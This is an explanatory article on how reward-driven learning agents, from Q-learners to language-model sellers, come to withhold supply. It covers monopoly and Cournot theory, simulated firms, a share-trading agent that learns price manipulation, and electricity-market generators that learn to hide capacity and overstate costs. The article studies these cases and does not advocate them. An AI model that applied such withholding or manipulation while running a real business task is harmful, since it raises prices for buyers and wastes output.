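# Revenue-maximizing AI agents that learn to withhold supply

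## How selling less can earn more

A seller withholds supply when it offers less of a good than it could sell at a price that covers its cost, in order to raise the price of the rest. Economists usually discuss this as a strategy of monopolists and cartels, but a computer program can learn it too. Suppose a program sets how much electricity a power plant offers, how much stock a shop puts on sale or how fast a mine digs, and its training rewards it for revenue or profit. It may learn by trial and error that selling less earns more, even if nobody instructs it to create a shortage.

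Whether a program learns to withhold supply depends first on whether withholding earns more. In ordinary price theory, that depends on how buyers respond to price, what a unit costs, how much stock the seller already has, and how many other sellers there are.

### Demand, cost and marginal revenue

Demand is the relation between the price of a good and the quantity that buyers will take. Imagine a market in which

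price = 100 − quantity.

In this market, 40 units sell for 60 each, but 80 units sell for 20 each. Every unit costs 20 to make, so the marginal cost (the cost of the last unit produced) is 20 at any level of output.

A price taker is a seller too small to affect the price. OpenStax's *How a Profit-Maximizing Monopoly Chooses Output and Price* explains that demand looks flat to such a seller. It can sell a little or a lot at the going price, so each extra unit adds its full price to revenue. A price taker therefore keeps producing as long as the price exceeds the cost of the next unit. A market of price takers expands until the price falls to 20, at the competitive output of 80 units.

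A sole seller is in a different position, because the whole demand curve is its own. It can sell a 41st unit only by lowering the price from 60 to 59, and it has to lower it for everybody. The new buyer brings in 59, the other 40 buyers each pay 1 less, and revenue rises by only 19. This net figure is the marginal revenue: the change in a seller's revenue from selling one more unit, counting the lower price on all its other units. Oregon State University's *Monopoly*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives the general formula:

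marginal revenue = p + Q × (Δp/ΔQ),

where p is the price, Q the quantity sold and Δp/ΔQ the change in price per extra unit. Since price falls as quantity rises, the last term is negative, and it grows with the number of units the seller is already selling. For a straight-line demand curve the result is simple. Marginal revenue starts at the same point as demand and falls twice as fast, so here it equals 100 − 2Q.

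Marginal revenue can be negative. OpenStax illustrates this with an invented drug maker, HealthPill, which can sell seven units at 600 each or eight at 500 each. The eighth unit brings in 500 but lowers the price of the other seven by 100 each, so revenue falls by 200. HealthPill would be better off not selling the eighth unit, even if it had cost nothing to make.

Selling less can earn more only if the seller has market power, the ability to move the market price by changing its own output or offers. Without it, Δp/ΔQ is zero, marginal revenue equals price, and holding units back only loses sales.

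### One seller, with two possible objectives

A profit maximizer should produce until marginal revenue equals marginal cost. In the example, 100 − 2Q = 20 gives an output of 40, at a price of 60. Revenue is 2,400, costs are 800 and profit is 1,600. The 41st unit would add 19 to revenue and 20 to cost, so the seller doesn't produce it, even though a buyer would pay 59 for it.

A revenue maximizer ignores cost and increases output until marginal revenue reaches zero. That happens at 50 units and a price of 50, with revenue of 2,500 and profit of 1,500. A seller rewarded for revenue therefore restricts output less than a seller rewarded for profit, who also has to consider the cost of each extra unit. In the HealthPill example, revenue peaks at six or seven units and profit at four or five.

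A revenue maximizer can even produce more than the competitive output. If each unit cost 60 instead of 20, the competitive output would be 40, but the revenue maximizer would still sell 50 units at a price of 50, losing 10 on each. In this market, a revenue maximizer withholds supply only if the unit cost is below 50, which is half the price at which demand falls to zero. A lone profit maximizer always withholds supply. With a straight demand curve and a constant unit cost, it makes exactly half the competitive output.

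Once the goods exist, maximizing profit and maximizing revenue become the same goal. Suppose the seller already has 80 units in its warehouse, and leftovers cost nothing to keep and will never be worth anything later. The 1,600 spent on making the units is gone whatever the seller does, so either kind of seller puts 50 units on sale at 50 each and keeps 30. That brings in 2,500, while selling all 80 would bring in 1,600. In this plainest form of withholding, finished goods sit unsold while buyers who would pay more than the goods cost to make go without.

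If the warehouse instead holds 45 units, marginal revenue at 45 is still positive (100 − 90 = 10), so either seller sells everything, at a price of 55. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot noted in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838) that a monopolist who cannot supply the most profitable quantity sells all he has. An experiment in which an agent starts with 45 units and sells them all therefore doesn't show that the agent would refrain from withholding, because it had no reason to withhold. If 45 is a production limit and each unit still costs 20 to make, the profit maximizer goes back to making 40, while the revenue maximizer makes all 45.

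A seller gains more from restricting supply when its customers have few alternatives and so keep buying as the price rises. Economists measure buyers' response to price by elasticity, the percentage fall in quantity sold for each one per cent rise in price. Oregon State University derives the Lerner index from the profit-maximizing rule. Under this formula, the share of the price that is markup over marginal cost equals one divided by the elasticity. At the profit maximizer's price of 60, elasticity is 1.5 and the markup is 40, or two thirds of the price, which matches the formula. At an elasticity of 4, the markup would be a quarter of the price.

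### What society loses

When output drops from 80 to 40, buyers pay 40 more for each of the 40 units they still get, which moves 1,600 from them to the seller. They also lose the 40 units that nobody makes any more. Macmillan's introductory economics textbook describes this second loss as mutually beneficial transactions that do not occur, because some people value another unit above its cost but will not pay the monopolist's price. Economists call it deadweight loss because nobody receives it.

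Just past the 40th unit on the demand curve, a buyer values the good at about 60 and it costs 20 to produce, so each missed sale loses about 40 in value. This loss per unit falls steadily to zero at the 80th unit, so the total loss is the area of a triangle 40 units wide and 40 high, which is 800. At the revenue maximizer's output of 50, the triangle is 30 by 30 and the loss is 450.

These figures assume that the seller never made the missing units. If the seller has made 80 and keeps 30, the cost of producing those 30 is already spent, so the loss is their full value to the buyers who go without. Those buyers would have paid between 20 and 50 each, 35 on average, for a total loss of 1,050. Withholding finished goods therefore does more than twice the damage of never producing them, at the same price and the same quantity sold.

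### Two sellers: restricting alone and restricting together

Most markets have more than one seller, so a seller's earnings also depend on how much its rivals sell. Cournot also worked out the standard model for this case. In a chapter on competition, he imagined two proprietors of identical springs who supply the same market at no cost. Each chooses how much to sell while taking the other's quantity as given. A seller's best response is the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others are doing.

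Suppose both sellers in the running example have a unit cost of 20 and maximize profit. If one produces q, the other's best response is (80 − q)/2. If the first seller begins at the monopoly output of 40, the second responds with 20, the first moves to 30, the second to 25, and the first to 27.5. The steps keep shrinking until both produce about 26.7. Neither can then gain by changing its quantity alone, so this is the Cournot equilibrium. Total output is about 53.3, the price is about 46.7, and each seller earns about 711.

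Two sellers produce more than a monopolist would, but far less than 80. *Cournot's duopoly model*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, shows more generally that as long as demand slopes down, price in this equilibrium exceeds marginal cost and total output is below the competitive level. The gap shrinks as the number of sellers grows. With four sellers, total output in the example is 64 and the price is 36; with nine, output is 72 and the price is 28.

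Sellers in a Cournot equilibrium restrict output without cooperating. Unless one seller's output already brings the price down to cost, the other earns the most by supplying half the additional amount that would do so. For instance, if one seller makes 40 units, the other earns nothing by making 40 but earns 400 by making 20. This is unilateral restriction, which means withholding that is profitable for a seller whatever its rivals do in response. A monopolist's withholding is also unilateral, because it has no rivals.

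If the two sellers each produced 20, the price would return to 60 and each would earn 800 instead of 711. But producing 20 is not the best response to a rival that produces 20. The online course chapter *Oligopoly*, which uses the same demand and cost, has an exercise in which one member of such a cartel produces 5 more units than agreed. The price falls to 55, the cheat's profit rises to 875 and the loyal member's falls to 700. The cheat would earn the most by producing 30, which would give it 900 and leave its partner with 600.

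Joint restriction means that several sellers each produce less than their own best response, so that all earn more. When they do so without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Cournot argued that each proprietor could gain for a time by departing from such an arrangement, that the reactions that followed would carry both further from it, and that "it can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement". He was perhaps too confident, because sellers who meet repeatedly can punish one another for overproducing, and the prospect of punishment may deter them. Either way, joint restriction, unlike unilateral restriction, needs something to stop each seller from producing more to earn extra profit.

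| Case | Total units sold | Price | Total revenue | Total profit | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price takers | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| One revenue maximizer | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 450 |
| One profit maximizer | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Two profit maximizers, Cournot equilibrium | 53.3 | 46.7 | 2,489 | 1,422 | 356 |
| Two profit maximizers, joint restriction | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 |

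*All units are made to order at a cost of 20 each.*

A price above cost is therefore not evidence of collusion. Two profit-maximizing agents that settle on 53 units in total are each acting in their own interest. If they settle on 42, they may be restricting supply jointly, though they may also have learned badly. The right benchmark also depends on the reward. Two *revenue* maximizers would sell about 66.7 units in total at their Cournot equilibrium and 50 if they restricted supply jointly. An observer who mistook them for profit maximizers could see 60 units, conclude that competition is healthy, and miss that both are selling less than their best response.

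### Telling withholding from other reasons to hold back

A seller can withhold supply in two ways. Physical withholding means not offering available units. Economic withholding means offering them at a price so far above cost that they are unlikely to sell. The owner of the 80 finished units can leave 30 off the market, or it can offer 50 for whatever they will fetch and ask 90 apiece for the other 30. Nobody will pay 90 while the first 50 are selling at a price of 50, so both methods have the same result.

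Energy regulators use the same pair of terms. The market monitor for MISO, a US grid operator, equated the two in a case before the federal energy regulator, FERC (2020), saying that a supplier that declares a plant unavailable is in effect offering it at an infinite price. The monitor complained that MISO's rules restrained high offers but exempted suppliers who lowered the declared capacity of their plants.

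Unsold units and high prices can also occur when no seller is withholding supply. If only 45 units exist, real scarcity puts the price at 55, nearly three times the cost of production, even though nobody has withheld anything. ACER (2024), the European Union's agency for cooperation among energy regulators, makes the same distinction in its guidance on market manipulation, noting that a shortage of generating capacity can push prices to extremes that supply and demand fully justify. Scarcity is artificial only when a seller could supply more at a price that covers its cost, but holds back because the extra supply would lower the price.

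Prudent reserves are harder to classify. A hydropower operator with a half-full reservoir can use its water today or next week. If it expects next week's price to be 70, each unit sold today has an opportunity cost of 70, the amount it could have earned later. Declining to sell at 50 is then sensible, and any price taker would do the same. ACER counts opportunity cost as part of marginal cost and names reservoir hydropower as an example. But an outsider cannot observe what the operator expects, and a seller with market power may influence next week's price as well as today's. A shopkeeper who holds extra stock in case of an unexpected rush raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

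An owner who reports a fault at a plant that could run is physically withholding supply. From outside, this looks the same as a real breakdown, which is not withholding, until somebody inspects the machinery. For doubtful outages, ACER suggests comparing the owner's conduct with what a competitive market participant would have done.

That comparison is useful beyond outages, especially for learning programs, because the definition of withholding contains the words "in order to" and a trained program's purpose is often unclear. One can still ask whether the program would hold back the same units if its own sales had no effect on the price. If it would, it is saving them for later, covering a risk or making a mistake. If it would sell them instead, the price effect explains the restraint, and this counts as withholding whether or not the program has anything like an intention.

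### The machine learning involved

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and then observes the result. After each action it receives a number called the reward, which for a selling agent might be the day's revenue. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, for choosing an action in each situation, such as "with 80 units in stock, offer 50". Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, making actions more likely when they are followed by more reward. The designer sets the reward and the permitted actions, and training produces the policy.

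Q-learning is a simple and much-studied learning method. It keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation (Q stands for that estimate, not for quantity). After every action, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. In a market that lasts a single day, there is no next action to count. If the current estimate for offering 50 units is 2,000, the sale brings in 2,500 and the step size is one tenth, the new estimate is 2,050. The method needs no demand curve or concept of marginal revenue. OpenStax describes a human monopolist in a similar position, who does not know the whole demand curve but can change output a little, see the effect on revenue and cost, and adjust.

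The agent also has to try actions that do not currently look best, which researchers call exploration. A common method is to pick an action at random a small fraction of the time. Without exploration, an agent that began by selling all 80 units could keep earning 1,600 a day and never discover that selling 50 earns 2,500.

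## How a single learning agent comes to restrict output

Suppose a sole seller with 80 finished units a day explores different quantities, and its reward is revenue. When it sells all 80, the price is 20 and it earns 1,600. If it happens to sell 79 one day, the price is 21 and it earns 1,659. The higher reward makes the agent more likely to sell 79 again. Later it may try 78, which earns 1,716. The agent needs no concept of scarcity, demand or buyers to learn this, because it only compares rewards, and the higher ones happen to come from selling fewer units.

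### One cut after another

An agent can learn to restrict output by following a very simple rule. If its last change raised the reward, it makes another change in the same direction, and if the last change lowered the reward, it reverses direction. *The Formation of Production Networks* (2025) uses this rule for the prices that simulated firms charge in a supply chain. In the running example, a seller that applies the rule to quantity cuts output from 80 to 50, one unit at a time. The next cut, to 49, lowers revenue from 2,500 to 2,499, so the seller reverses direction and then hovers near 50.

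A faster rule takes larger steps where revenue is changing quickly:

new quantity = old quantity + step size × estimated marginal revenue.

*Complex dynamics of knowledgeable monopoly models with gradient mechanisms* (Li, Fu and Niu, 2023) analyses the version for profit, in which a monopolist changes its output in proportion to marginal profit. It distinguishes a "knowledgeable" monopolist, who knows the demand curve and can calculate the effect of a change in output, from a "limited" one, who knows only the outputs and prices of the last two periods. Two periods are enough to estimate that effect. For example, going from 79 units to 80 changes revenue by −59, close to the true marginal revenue of −60 at 80 units.

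With a step size of 0.1 and exact marginal revenue, the revenue learner moves as follows.

| Step | Quantity | Price | Revenue | Marginal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | −60 |
| 1 | 74 | 26 | 1,924 | −48 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 2,131 | −38.4 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 34.6 | 2,264 | −30.7 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 2,490 | −6.4 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 2,500 | −0.7 |

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50. An agent that learns to maximize profit, and makes its goods to order at a cost of 20 each, moves towards 40 in the same way, going from 80 to 72 and then to 65.6.

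With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the revenue learner's output would alternate between 80 and 20 forever. Li and colleagues prove that, with curved demand, their two models can produce chaos, in which output never settles into a repeating pattern. One of the models also has two stable resting points, so the starting quantity determines where the seller ends up. An agent whose output fluctuates may therefore be learning badly despite a strong incentive to withhold supply.

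Sellers can also learn to increase revenue by adjusting prices instead of quantities. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) studies sellers that experiment with their prices, fit a straight line to the resulting sales, and move towards the price that looks best on that line. In the long run, each seller's price rises exactly when a higher price would bring in more revenue, given how the experiments lead it to expect rivals to respond. *Learning Underspecified Models* (2022) describes a result by Besbes and Zeevi, who showed that a monopolist fitting a straight line can still learn the best price for a class of curved demand functions.

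### How long discovery takes

Some learning methods find the restricted quantity quickly and others hardly at all. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compared several on a sole producer. The price is 4 − bq plus a little noise, where q is output and b is how steeply the price falls as output rises. The producer's reward is revenue minus a production cost of q²/2 and a small charge for changing output from one period to the next. Each method had 500 periods to learn, and Rawat repeated every run with 20 sets of random numbers.

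The best policy in Rawat's study is to withhold output, although Rawat does not present it as a study of withholding. With b at 0.5, 1 and 2, price equals marginal cost at outputs of about 2.67, 2 and 1.33. The most profitable steady outputs are 2, 1.33 and 0.8, or 25, 33 and 40 per cent lower.

One method assumed that demand was a straight line, was given its own costs, and re-estimated the line after every sale. Over the 500 periods it earned only four to six units of profit less than a producer that was fully informed from the start. In the market with the flattest demand, it ended within about 0.06 of the ideal output. Q-learning earned 840 to 990 less than the informed producer. In the flattest market, that shortfall was nearly half of the roughly 2,000 available. In the steepest, it was more than the 800 or so that the informed producer could earn, so the Q-learner lost money overall.

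Rawat's Q-learner failed to restrict output mostly because it had too few periods to learn. It kept a separate estimate for each of 10,000 combinations of last period's output, last period's price and this period's output, and in 500 periods it could update at most a twentieth of them. By contrast, a method that fits a line uses each sale to update its estimates for every quantity. A Q-learner's failure to restrict output in a short trial is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a long one, or of what a better method would do in the same market.

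A language model that knows the demand curve may need no trial and error to find the most profitable price. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave a language model the demand and profit formulas for a sole seller of two products and asked it to set the prices once. For each product, 48 of 50 runs produced a price within 5 per cent of the most profitable one. The model could calculate these prices from the formulas, so the result doesn't show that it would find them from sales alone. The paper also notes that language models are trained on text that includes textbook accounts of competition and oligopoly, so such a seller doesn't start from scratch as a Q-learner does.

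### When the agent misses the gain

How much a seller can gain by withholding supply depends on its share of the market. Suppose many sellers together supply 80 units at a price of 20, and one of them has 1 per cent of the market, or 0.8 units. If it halves its sales and the others change nothing, the price rises to 20.4 and its revenue falls from 16 to 8.16. In this market, a revenue-maximizing agent gains from a small cut only if it sells more than 20 units, a quarter of the total, because below that its marginal revenue is positive.

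For an agent rewarded for profit, whether halving output helps depends on the starting price. At a price of 20, halving output raises the small seller's profit from zero to only 0.16, and even that gain disappears if rivals produce more to replace the missing output. At a price of 25, the seller's 1 per cent share would be 0.75 units, and halving it would lower profit from 3.75 to about 2.

Random price changes can hide a real gain from selling less. Suppose the daily price in the sole seller's market varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10. Daily revenue from 80 units then has a standard deviation of about 800, while selling 79 units instead raises average revenue by only 59. The agent would need about 1,450 days at each quantity before the difference in average revenue reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. Selling 50 units instead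 of 80 raises average revenue by 900, and five days at each quantity would be enough to detect that. An agent that tries large changes in quantity may therefore learn within two weeks that selling less raises revenue, while one that tries only small changes may miss this for years.

The agent also has to try the actions that make withholding profitable. A program that can only switch a plant fully on or off will earn either 1,600 from 80 units or nothing, so it never learns that 50 units would earn more. It could still discover economic withholding if it also sets the offer price.

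Delayed effects are harder to learn from. If today's price is 100 minus the quantity sold yesterday, a seller that has been selling 80 units a day and cuts to 79 for one day loses 20 in revenue that day, because the price is still 20. The next day it sells 80 units at 21 and gains 80. An agent trained only on each day's revenue learns not to cut. An agent that gives tomorrow's reward more than a quarter of the weight of today's can learn to cut, provided that it observes the price and so can connect the higher revenue with the earlier cut.

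Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this kind of delayed effect on a simulated share trader. The agent had to begin and end each run with no shares, so it could profit on average only by moving the price. An order ten times as large moved the price only about a quarter more, so many modest purchases raised the price more than one large sale lowered it. The agent observed only the time, the price and its own holdings. After 500 training runs, it had learned to buy in each of the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last.

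At low and intermediate levels of market noise, this strategy made a statistically significant profit in 1,000 new simulations. At the intermediate level, it beat a conventional method that was given the correct form of the market's response but had to estimate its parameters from a sample of the same size. At the highest level, which is the most realistic because it was derived from the price movements of Microsoft shares, neither the agent nor any other method made a significant profit.

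The agent also had help from the paper's reward formula, which by itself favours buying because at each step it adds the price times the amount bought and subtracts a trading cost. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first. The experiment is better evidence that noise can stop an agent from learning than that an agent will find a delayed price effect unaided.

A learner that misjudges demand can also stop at the wrong price. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) considers a monopolist that is wrong about how strongly buyers respond to price and tries to learn the overall level of demand. If it overestimates buyers' sensitivity, it can settle on a price that seems to confirm the mistake. In the running example, a revenue maximizer that believes buyers are twice as sensitive as they are could settle at a price of 33.3 and sales of 66.7. Its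 sales would match its forecasts every day, so it would have no reason to try the more profitable price of 50.

Such mistakes can also lead to less output. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe a monopolist whose sales today make sales tomorrow more likely, as when customers form a habit. If the monopolist believes that today's sales don't affect tomorrow's demand, it chooses whichever price earns most today. A patient seller that understood the effect would always charge the lower price, so the mistaken seller can charge too much and sell too little.

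### Training on recorded prices

Developers often train trading and selling agents on historical data, because experiments in a live market are expensive. In the usual replay, the recorded prices stay the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the seller sold 80 units a day at 20 during the recorded period. In the replay, selling 80 earns 1,600 and selling 79 earns 1,580. Each unit held back appears to cost 20, so the agent learns to sell as much as it can, as a price taker would. If it had 100 units, selling them all would earn 2,000 in the replay but nothing in the real market, because the price would fall to zero.

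Some developers state openly that they assume their agents have a negligible effect on price. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trains agents that quote prices at which they will buy and sell bets on future events. The paper acknowledges making this assumption, since the traders in its historical data do not respond to the agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) instead places its agent among simulated traders, some of whom react to it. In this simulation, larger orders moved the price further, and the price recovered less after a sale when some of the simulated traders were also selling.

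A developer can also use a formula to make recorded prices react to an agent's trades. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained agents on the same history of the NASDAQ 100 shares under two assumptions about trading costs. In one version, each trade cost a flat 0.1 per cent. In the other, an agent's orders moved the price against it, and larger orders moved it more. With its standard settings, the learning algorithm TD3 traded 19 per cent of its portfolio a day under the flat fee and 1 per cent when its orders moved prices. Its daily trading costs fell from $200,000 to $8,000.

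That was the most extreme case. Once Abbade and Costa had tuned the settings, the same comparison gave 4 per cent and 3 per cent. In a different version of the task, the tuned agent traded slightly more when its orders moved the price. A price response in training gives the agent a reason to hold back, but how much it holds back depends on the algorithm and the task. These agents were also limiting their trading costs, which is milder than creating a shortage.

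An agent can learn the demand curve from recorded data, instead of learning to take the price as given, if the seller varied its own output in the past and the record shows which price followed which quantity. But the variation has to be of a useful kind, as another experiment in Rawat's survey shows. A simulated firm offers discounts of up to 25 per cent to customers who come to expect them, so generous discounts today weaken demand later. Of six policies, never discounting was the best. Rawat then tried to rank the six using only records of past sales.

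The rankings from one standard method had almost no correlation with the truth (−0.04) when the records came from discounts chosen at random for each customer. Random discounts average out, so the records hardly ever included customers who had grown used to paying full price. Three quarters of the situations that would arise under a policy of never discounting lay at or beyond the edge of the data. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the records came from a mixture of past policies that included long spells at full price. Similarly, a seller whose records contain only scattered days of low output may be unable to learn what a sustained restriction would earn.

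Economists often want to model price takers, which can be difficult when an agent trains in a market that reacts to it. When one learning agent represents a whole economy of small firms, its choices change market conditions that each small firm would take as given. *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (2025) finds that a naive simulation of this kind departs from the market equilibrium. The paper corrects this by having the agent learn against market-wide conditions instead of in a simulated market that it can influence.

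An agent trained as a price taker will keep selling everything if its policy is frozen at deployment. If it keeps learning, its new data will come from a market that reacts to its output, so it can compare 1,600 with 1,659 and may stop acting as a price taker.

### One learning firm among a hundred

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest test of a trial-and-error seller in a market that reacts. It uses an existing simulated economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 makers of consumer goods, and replaces between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms with Q-learning agents. Each period a firm chooses a price and a production target, and it cannot store unsold goods.

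The other firms follow a fixed rule of thumb. A firm raises its price if it sells out while charging less than average, and lowers it if it has unsold goods while charging more than average. Otherwise, it adjusts production to match demand. A learning firm observes how its price compares with the average and how its production compares with demand for its goods. Its reward is its inflation-adjusted profit, with a heavy penalty for bankruptcy. Training lasted 100 runs of 5,000 periods each.

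Brusatin and colleagues varied competition by changing how many firms each buyer visits. A buyer visits a few firms at random, buys from the cheapest first, and moves on to the next if it has money left. When buyers visited only two or three firms (the paper is inconsistent about whether three is few enough), a single learning firm produced very little and charged very high prices. It sold far less than its rivals, but its revenue stayed high and its costs were low.

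A buyer who visits two firms can choose only between those two, however many others exist. When the cheaper one runs out, the other can charge that buyer almost anything. This explains how the learner could profit from restriction despite being one firm in a hundred, which seems to conflict with the arithmetic for a seller with 1 per cent of the market. The number of firms in an industry can therefore be a poor guide to whether a learning agent will find restriction profitable.

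When buyers visited more firms, the lone learner instead kept its price just below its competitors' and sold much more than they did, a strategy the authors call dumping. When buyers visited five firms and three or more learners shared a single policy, undercutting was no longer profitable. The learners then charged about the market price and produced moderate amounts, and their profits fell sharply.

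When buyers still visited five firms but each learner had its own policy, the learners split into groups. With four learners, some undercut while others charged the market price. With 15, a third group also appeared, which sold little at high prices, and all three strategies were present with 20. On average, these learners earned more than those that shared a policy. They could not communicate, and whether dividing the market this way counts as coordination is a question about joint restriction, which needs different evidence.

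The experiment shows that a Q-learning algorithm rewarded only for profit can learn to keep output low and prices high, and that the same algorithm with the same reward learns high output and low prices when buyers can compare more sellers. It is unclear whether the high-price firm was withholding supply in the strict sense. It chose price and production together, so it may have raised its price first and then cut production to match the few remaining sales. The paper also does not calculate how much the firm could have sold at a price that covered its cost. Goods in the model perish, so the firm was producing less rather than leaving finished stock unsold.

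Brusatin and colleagues also report that total output in the economy was above the baseline whatever the number of learning firms. In all those tests, buyers visited five firms, a setting in which many of the learners undercut their rivals or charged the market price. Some learners restricted output in the runs with 15 or more separate learners, but the others more than made up for it. Brusatin and colleagues did not report total output for an economy in which buyers visit only two firms, where restricting output was the lone learner's best strategy.

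## Power plants and batteries in electricity markets

Electricity markets give sellers unusually good opportunities to withhold supply. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and most customers pay a retail rate that doesn't follow the wholesale price, so they don't cut back when it rises. Crowded power lines can also split a large market into small ones with few sellers. *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from California, where at noon on 27 May 2024 the base price was about $4 per megawatt-hour (MWh), while congestion prices in some areas reached $120.

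Researchers have tested learning agents in simulated power markets since the early 2000s. The early agents ran power plants, while some recent ones run batteries, which withhold supply differently and are harder to police.

### How one missing plant raises the price

In a typical wholesale power auction, each plant offers an amount of electricity for a given hour and names the lowest price it will accept. The market operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until it has enough to meet demand. It then uses uniform pricing, paying every accepted plant the price of the most expensive accepted offer. A small seller does best by offering its power at cost, because it will receive the market price anyway and a higher offer only risks leaving the plant idle.

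A company with several plants can earn more. Suppose customers need 90 MWh in an hour, whatever the price, and four plants are available.

| Plant | Owner | Maximum output | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Company X | 40 MWh | 10 |
| Coal | Company Y | 30 MWh | 20 |
| Gas | Company X | 30 MWh | 40 |
| Oil | Company Z | 40 MWh | 90 |

If every plant offers all its power at cost, the operator takes everything from the nuclear and coal plants and 20 MWh from the gas plant, which sets the price at 40. Company X earns a profit of 1,200, all from the nuclear plant. The gas plant makes no profit because the price equals its cost.

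Now suppose Company X reports that the gas plant is broken. The operator has to buy the last 20 MWh from the oil plant, and the price rises to 90. The nuclear plant produces the same amount as before, but its profit increases to 3,200. Company Y's profit more than triples too, although it has done nothing.

Company X can earn even more by keeping the gas plant in the auction and offering its power at 89. The operator still chooses gas over oil, so the plant sells its 20 MWh at more than twice its cost.

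| What Company X does with the gas plant | Price | Company X's profit | Company Y's profit | Buyers pay | Cost of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers it at cost | 40 | 1,200 | 600 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Withholds it | 90 | 3,200 | 2,100 | 8,100 | 2,800 |
| Offers it at 89 | 89 | 4,140 | 2,070 | 8,010 | 1,800 |

No customer goes without power in any of these cases, because demand is fixed. When the gas plant stands idle, burning oil instead costs society an extra 1,000. When the gas plant sells at 89, nothing is wasted, but buyers pay far more. Power market researchers usually use the term "economic withholding" more broadly, for any offer above cost, even if the power still sells.

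Both strategies are unilateral, since they are profitable for Company X even though its rivals offer all their supply at cost. But physical withholding is profitable only because Company X also owns the nuclear plant. A company that owned only the gas plant would make no profit whether it withheld the plant or offered it at cost.

If the oil plant is closed for repairs, Company X has even more power over the price. The other plants can then produce only 70 MWh, so the operator must buy from the gas plant at almost any price. Economists call a seller pivotal when the market cannot meet demand without its capacity. A seller can be pivotal even when the market has spare capacity overall, as it does here.

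### Early experiments with learning generators

*Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets* (Tellidou and Bakirtzis, 2007) simulates generators that sell power over a grid with two connection points. Each generator uses a modified form of Q-learning to choose a quantity and a price for each hour. *Capacity Withholding in Restructured Wholesale Power Markets* (Li and Tesfatsion, 2009) reports that these generators learned to withhold capacity even when they had only public price data.

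Unlike that experiment, *Co-Learning Patterns As Emergent Market Phenomena* (Li and Tesfatsion, 2010) compared physical with economic withholding. It simulated five generating companies on a grid with five connection points and focused on one company, located close to the customers, that had 520 megawatts (MW) of capacity and was pivotal in most hours. Demand followed the same pattern every day and did not respond to price.

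The company used a simple form of reinforcement learning and made one offer each day for the next day's market. In the main tests of this company, its four rivals always reported their true costs and capacities. Li and Tesfatsion ran each version 30 times, for up to 1,000 simulated days.

| What the pivotal company could learn to do | Average daily earnings at the end |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it reported its true cost and capacity) | $56,016 |
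| Hide up to 5% of its capacity | $92,831 |
| Overstate its costs | $1,699,368 |
| Both | $2,000,585 |

When the company could only hide capacity, it learned to hide 4.7 per cent on average, close to both the limit and the most profitable choice. This raised its earnings by about two thirds. When it could only overstate costs, it learned to report that its first unit of power cost about $91 rather than the true $25, and its earnings rose thirtyfold.

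Li and Tesfatsion conclude that economic withholding is much more profitable than physical withholding. The four-plant example supports this, because an overpriced plant may still sell its power while an idle one cannot. But the size of the difference also reflects the limits they set. The company could multiply its reported costs several times but could hide no more than 5 per cent of its capacity. They chose that limit partly to ensure that supply always met demand. The company's earnings from physical withholding were still rising as the limit increased from 1 to 5 per cent, so it might have gained much more if allowed to hide more capacity.

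When the company overstated its costs, some rivals gained and others lost. A small, expensive plant's daily earnings rose from $142 to about $253,000. Two small, cheap plants lost all their sales because the operator had to shut them down to make room on a crowded power line for power from elsewhere. The rivals kept offering their power at cost, so neither outcome required them to learn anything.

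In another test, the largest of the five companies learned alongside the pivotal one. The largest company's earnings nearly quadrupled, to about $130,000 a day, but the pivotal company still earned about $1.69 million, almost the same as before. The pivotal company's high earnings therefore didn't depend on a rival's restraint, which is good evidence that it restricted supply on its own.

The 2009 experiments let all five companies learn at once, and the results for physical withholding were much less clear. With fixed demand, three companies earned more and two earned less when all five could also hide capacity. The five hid similar shares of their capacity, all well under the permitted maximum, and these shares almost doubled when Li and Tesfatsion raised the limit from 5 to 10 per cent. Companies that chose at random how much to hide would produce the same pattern, so these agents may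 have learned very little about physical withholding. They had only about 100 days to learn and 1,000 possible offers to choose from.

Buyers' sensitivity to price made a larger difference. When Li and Tesfatsion replaced fixed demand with buyers who responded fully to price, every company's earnings fell sharply, because none was pivotal any longer and a company that priced its offer too high risked losing the sale to a rival.

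In both sets of experiments, Li and Tesfatsion first tried many settings of the learning method and kept those that led to high earnings. In the 2009 work, they chose the settings under which the five companies earned the most as a group. A developer who tunes competing agents this way makes high prices more likely before the experiment begins, even without instructing any agent to raise them.

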